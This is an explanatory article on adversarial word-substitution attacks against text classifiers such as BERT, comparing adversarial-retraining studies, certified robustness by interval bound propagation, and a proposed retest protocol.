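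A successful repair is weaker evidence about the cause. Suppose 1,000 training reviews contain "film", 600 of them positive, and 1,000 contain "movie", 400 of them positive. No review contains both words. Copying all the "movie" reviews and changing the word to "film" adds 400 positive and 600 negative reviews, so "film" appears in 1,000 positive and 1,000 negative reviews. This removes the association between "film" and praise, but it also trains the model on many phrases in a new wording. The repair could work whether the cause was the association or the unfamiliar phrasing.

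### Four retraining experiments

Four groups retrained models on the output of their attacks and came to different conclusions:

| Study | Model and task | Added to the training data | Result of the retest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alzantot and colleagues | LSTM, long film reviews | 1,000 adversarial examples | No gain in robustness |
| Morris and colleagues | BERT, short film reviews | 7,382 examples from TextFooler, or 825 from its stricter version | No significant change |
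| Jin and colleagues | BERT, short film reviews | Successful attacks on the training set | After-attack accuracy rose from 11.5% to 18.7% |
| Jin and colleagues | BERT, sentence pairs | Successful attacks on the training set | After-attack accuracy rose from 4.0% to 8.3% |
| Ribeiro and colleagues | Image questions | Training questions edited with 4 rules | Errors caused by the rules fell from 12.6% to 1.4% |
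| Ribeiro and colleagues | Film reviews | Training reviews edited with 16 rules | Errors caused by the rules fell from 12.6% to 3.4% |

Ribeiro's group retrained the models using the replacement rules that at least 20 of their 26 experts had accepted. Retraining barely affected ordinary performance. The error rate rose from 44.4% to 45.7% on image questions and fell from 22.1% to 21.3% on reviews, changes no larger than a different random start would produce. The group trained the sentiment model on Rotten Tomatoes reviews and tested it on IMDB sentences, so the repair also worked on text from a different source.

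The starting figure of 12.6% is probably a little too high, because the group chose the rules using the same validation data. They don't report results for a copy of the model retrained without the edited texts, so part of the fall could have happened anyway. But a fall to 1.4% is probably too large to explain this way.

### Why the results differ

The studies differ mainly in how they retested. Ribeiro and colleagues applied the same rules to validation inputs, while the other three groups ran a new search against the retrained model. A new search can exploit any remaining weakness, so it can succeed almost as often as before even if the repair removed most of the errors.

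Suppose 20 different edits flip the model's answer to a review, and retraining has a 90% chance of fixing each one, independently of the others. The chance that it fixes all 20 is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. The attack therefore still succeeds on about 88% of such reviews, even though retraining has fixed 90% of the individual errors.

Another difference is that a rule makes the same change in many training texts, which gives the model a consistent pattern to learn, while a search changes different words in each text. Alzantot's retrained model got nearly 100% of the 1,000 added examples right but was no more robust on the test set, which suggests that it had memorised them. The group took this as evidence that their attack's edits were varied.

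Neither explanation accounts for the disagreement between Jin's group and Morris's group. Both retrained BERT on TextFooler's examples from short film reviews and then ran a new attack. Morris's group trained five models on each dataset and found that robustness varied widely between random starts, and even between stages of the same training run. They suggest that Jin's group may have trained one model on each dataset and happened to see an improvement.

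The gain in after-attack accuracy could plausibly be due to chance. Suppose that this accuracy has a standard deviation of 4 percentage points between copies of a model trained on the same data. If one original copy is compared with one retrained copy, chance alone would produce a gain at least as large as the 7.2 points that Jin's group found on reviews about one time in ten. If averages over five copies of each are compared, it would do so about once in 450. Even if the gain is real, it is small. If the retrained model's ordinary accuracy was still 86%, TextFooler flipped about 78% of its correct answers, compared with 87% before.

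Wrong labels could also make retraining less useful. All the added examples kept their original labels, even where an edit had made the label doubtful. In the experiment by Morris and colleagues, adding TextFooler's examples slightly lowered ordinary accuracy, while adding those from the stricter version slightly raised it. But neither set made the model significantly more robust, so wrong labels can't be the whole explanation.

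The gains from retraining can survive a new search if the added examples cover enough of the search space. In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) added four randomly edited versions of every training text. This raised a convolutional network's accuracy under the genetic attack from 7.9% to 35.2% on long film reviews. They added far more examples than Alzantot's group did, and their version of the attack could replace each word only once. The retrained model still failed when the attack changed many words at once. The median review had about 10³¹ allowed versions, so random examples could cover only a tiny share of them.

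### Later adversarial training

In 2025, Ahmed and colleagues reported that BAE, the strongest attack on their Bangla sentiment classifiers, still succeeded 54.2% of the time after adversarial training. They had retrained five models on each of four datasets, using paraphrases, back-translations, or examples from all their attacks. The table shows the average success rate of four attacks against the retrained models.

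| Attack | Trained on paraphrases | Trained on back-translations | Trained on all attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAE | 56.2% | 54.8% | 51.7% |
| TextFooler | 33.5% | 32.0% | 30.9% |
| Back-translation | 22.9% | 20.9% | 20.7% |
| Paraphrase | 16.4% | 15.4% | 14.1% |

Training on all the attacks gave the lowest rates, but the combined set probably also contained more examples. The study has no results for the models before adversarial training, so the size of the benefit, if any, is unknown. It also used a single random seed, and nobody checked whether the edited texts kept their correct labels.

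Models trained on paraphrases resisted the paraphrase attack slightly less well than models trained on back-translations, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the models learned to handle each kind of edit. The choice of pretrained model mattered much more than the choice of training examples. BAE flipped 40.2% of the correct answers from MuRIL, a model for Indian languages, and 64.2% of those from BanglishBERT.

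Methods that build the attack into training have had better results. ATFL generates adversarial texts using the model's gradients, and ASCC trains the model on the worst points in the region between a word's vector and those of its synonyms. In *S-GBT*, Bouri, Erradi and Saoud (2026) tested both on a convolutional network for film reviews. Its accuracy under the PWWS attack was 0.6% with ordinary training, 63.6% with ATFL and 74.0% with ASCC. Accuracy on unaltered reviews fell from 89.7% to about 85% with both methods. These methods require access to the model's parameters, but a tester can check the results with black-box queries.

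A developer who can't retrain may try to detect edited texts instead. *RTD-Guard* masks the words that look most like replacements and checks whether the model's confidence changes sharply, which takes only two queries. Detection may stop an attacker, but it doesn't repair the failure, so a user who naturally writes "film" could still get the wrong answer.

### What a certificate proves

Unlike a failed search, a robustness certificate proves that no allowed edit to a particular text can change the model's correct answer. Robust accuracy is the share of texts for which the model is right on the original and on every allowed version. A certificate bounds it from below and an attack bounds it from above:

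certified accuracy ≤ robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack.

Both bounds must use the same set of substitutions, because an attack that draws synonyms from HowNet can succeed on a text whose certificate covers only counter-fitted neighbours.

Jia and colleagues calculate certificates with interval bound propagation, which replaces exact values with ranges:

1. For each word, take its vector and the vectors of all its allowed substitutes. Record the smallest and largest value of each coordinate. These ranges form a box that contains all the vectors.
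2. At each layer of the network, calculate the range of values that the incoming ranges allow. For a weighted sum, the maximum uses the top of the range where a weight is positive and the bottom where it is negative.
3. Issue a certificate if the correct label wins throughout the final range.

The box also contains points that match no real word, so the method can fail to certify a text that is safe. Suppose a classifier outputs "negative" when a word's two coordinates add up to less than 1.5. Let "dull" be (1, 0) and "slow" be (0, 1). Each pair adds up to 1, so the classifier is right on both words. But the box allows each coordinate to be anywhere from 0 to 1, so the sum could be as high as 2, and the method does not certify the text.

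Robust training makes the ranges narrower. It minimises

(1 − κ) × ordinary loss + κ × upper bound on the worst-case loss,

where κ sets the weight on robustness. The model also learns word vectors that fit more tightly into their boxes. The table shows both bounds for a convolutional network on long film reviews and a simple word-vector model on sentence pairs.

| Task and training | Certified accuracy | Accuracy under the genetic attack | Gap |
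|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, ordinary | 0.1% | 7.9% | 7.8 points |
| Reviews, random edits added | 0.3% | 35.2% | 34.9 points |
| Reviews, robust training | 74.2% | 75.0% | 0.8 points |
| Pairs, ordinary | 2.3% | 40.5% | 38.2 points |
| Pairs, random edits added | 7.7% | 68.5% | 60.8 points |
| Pairs, robust training | 72.7% | 75.0% | 2.3 points |

These figures are from the preprint. The abstract of the conference version by Jia and colleagues gives slightly higher accuracy under attack on reviews, 12% for ordinary training and 41% with random edits added.

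The true robust accuracy of the network trained on random edits could be anywhere between 0.3% and 35.2%. A stronger attack might lower the upper figure, or a better proof method might raise the lower one. With robust training, only 8 reviews in 1,000 remain unresolved, so a stronger search over the same substitutions could find very few additional failures.

Robust training lowered ordinary accuracy from 89% to 81% on reviews and from 83% to 79% on pairs. Calculating certificates for 1,000 reviews took five seconds, while running the genetic attack on them took over three hours.

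Jia and colleagues also considered giving every group of neighbouring words the same vector, so that swapping one for another could not change the model's answer. But chains of neighbours connect words with very different meanings. In a vocabulary of 50,000 words, 19,122 would have ended up in one group, including "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible". The model would no longer have been oversensitive to swaps within a group, but it would have been severely overstable because it could not tell those words apart.

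Calculating these intervals requires the model's parameters, and the intervals widen with each layer. According to *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022), they become too loose to use on BERT. The paper's own method certified 76.5% accuracy on IMDB reviews and 90.6% on Yelp reviews.

### A "certified" figure that comes from an attack

Bouri and colleagues report "90.7% certified robust accuracy" for S-GBT on a dataset of questions sorted by topic. But this figure is the model's accuracy under a particle swarm attack, so it is an upper bound on robust accuracy. They don't report how many texts they could certify.

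Their method does include a theorem. If the input vector x changes by δ, then output i changes by at most

Σⱼ Mᵢⱼ|δⱼ| + ½ Σⱼₖ Tᵢⱼₖ|δⱼ||δₖ|,

where M limits the slope of the output and T limits its curvature, meaning how fast the slope changes. S-GBT adds penalties on both to the training loss. The paper says that this gives tighter guarantees than GBM, an earlier method from the same group that limits only the slope. But M already limits the slope everywhere, so the first sum is a valid bound without the second. If a function's slope never exceeds 2, moving the input by 0.1 can't change the output by more than 0.2, however much the function curves. The curvature penalty may help training, but the extra term can only loosen the bound.

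The 90.7% also counts only questions that the model answered correctly before the attack, and the model's accuracy without an attack was 63.3%. Over all questions, it answered about 0.633 × 0.907 = 57% correctly under attack. The same adjustment reverses the ranking of two convolutional networks on film reviews. Under the particle swarm attack, S-GBT kept 92.3% of its correct answers and GBM kept 84.3%. But GBM had more correct answers before the attack, so its accuracy under attack was 76%, compared with 73% for S-GBT.

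### A retest protocol

These experiments suggest the following procedure:

1. Before the repair, set aside inputs that neither the search nor the retraining will use.
2. Train at least five copies with the repair and five without it, each from a different random start.
3. Apply the original rules to the inputs set aside, along with a control edit of the same size.
4. Measure accuracy on unedited inputs, and on edits that change the correct answer, such as antonyms. A model that has learned to ignore changes of wording may ignore these too.
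5. Run a new search against every copy, with the same constraints and query budget as before, and have people review the examples.
6. Run a different attack, with a kind of edit that the repair didn't use. If the repair used synonyms, try misspellings or paraphrases. Include a label-only search in case the model has merely become overconfident.

Many of the old adversarial examples may fail to transfer to a retrained model even if the retraining repaired nothing, so trying them again is not enough to show that the failure was repaired.

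The results of the rules and the new searches are most useful together:

| Original rules on new inputs | New searches | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Flip rate falls to that of the control edit | Fewer confirmed errors with both attacks | The repair helped with more than the described failure |
| Flip rate falls to that of the control edit | Fewer errors with the original attack only | The repair covers one kind of edit |
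| Flip rate falls to that of the control edit | As many errors as before | The description was right, but the model has other failures |
| Flip rate barely changes | As many errors as before | The model memorised the added examples, or the description was wrong |

If the new searches still find many errors, the tester can group them and look for the next rule. If the errors follow the old pattern in a slightly different context, the original description was probably too narrow.
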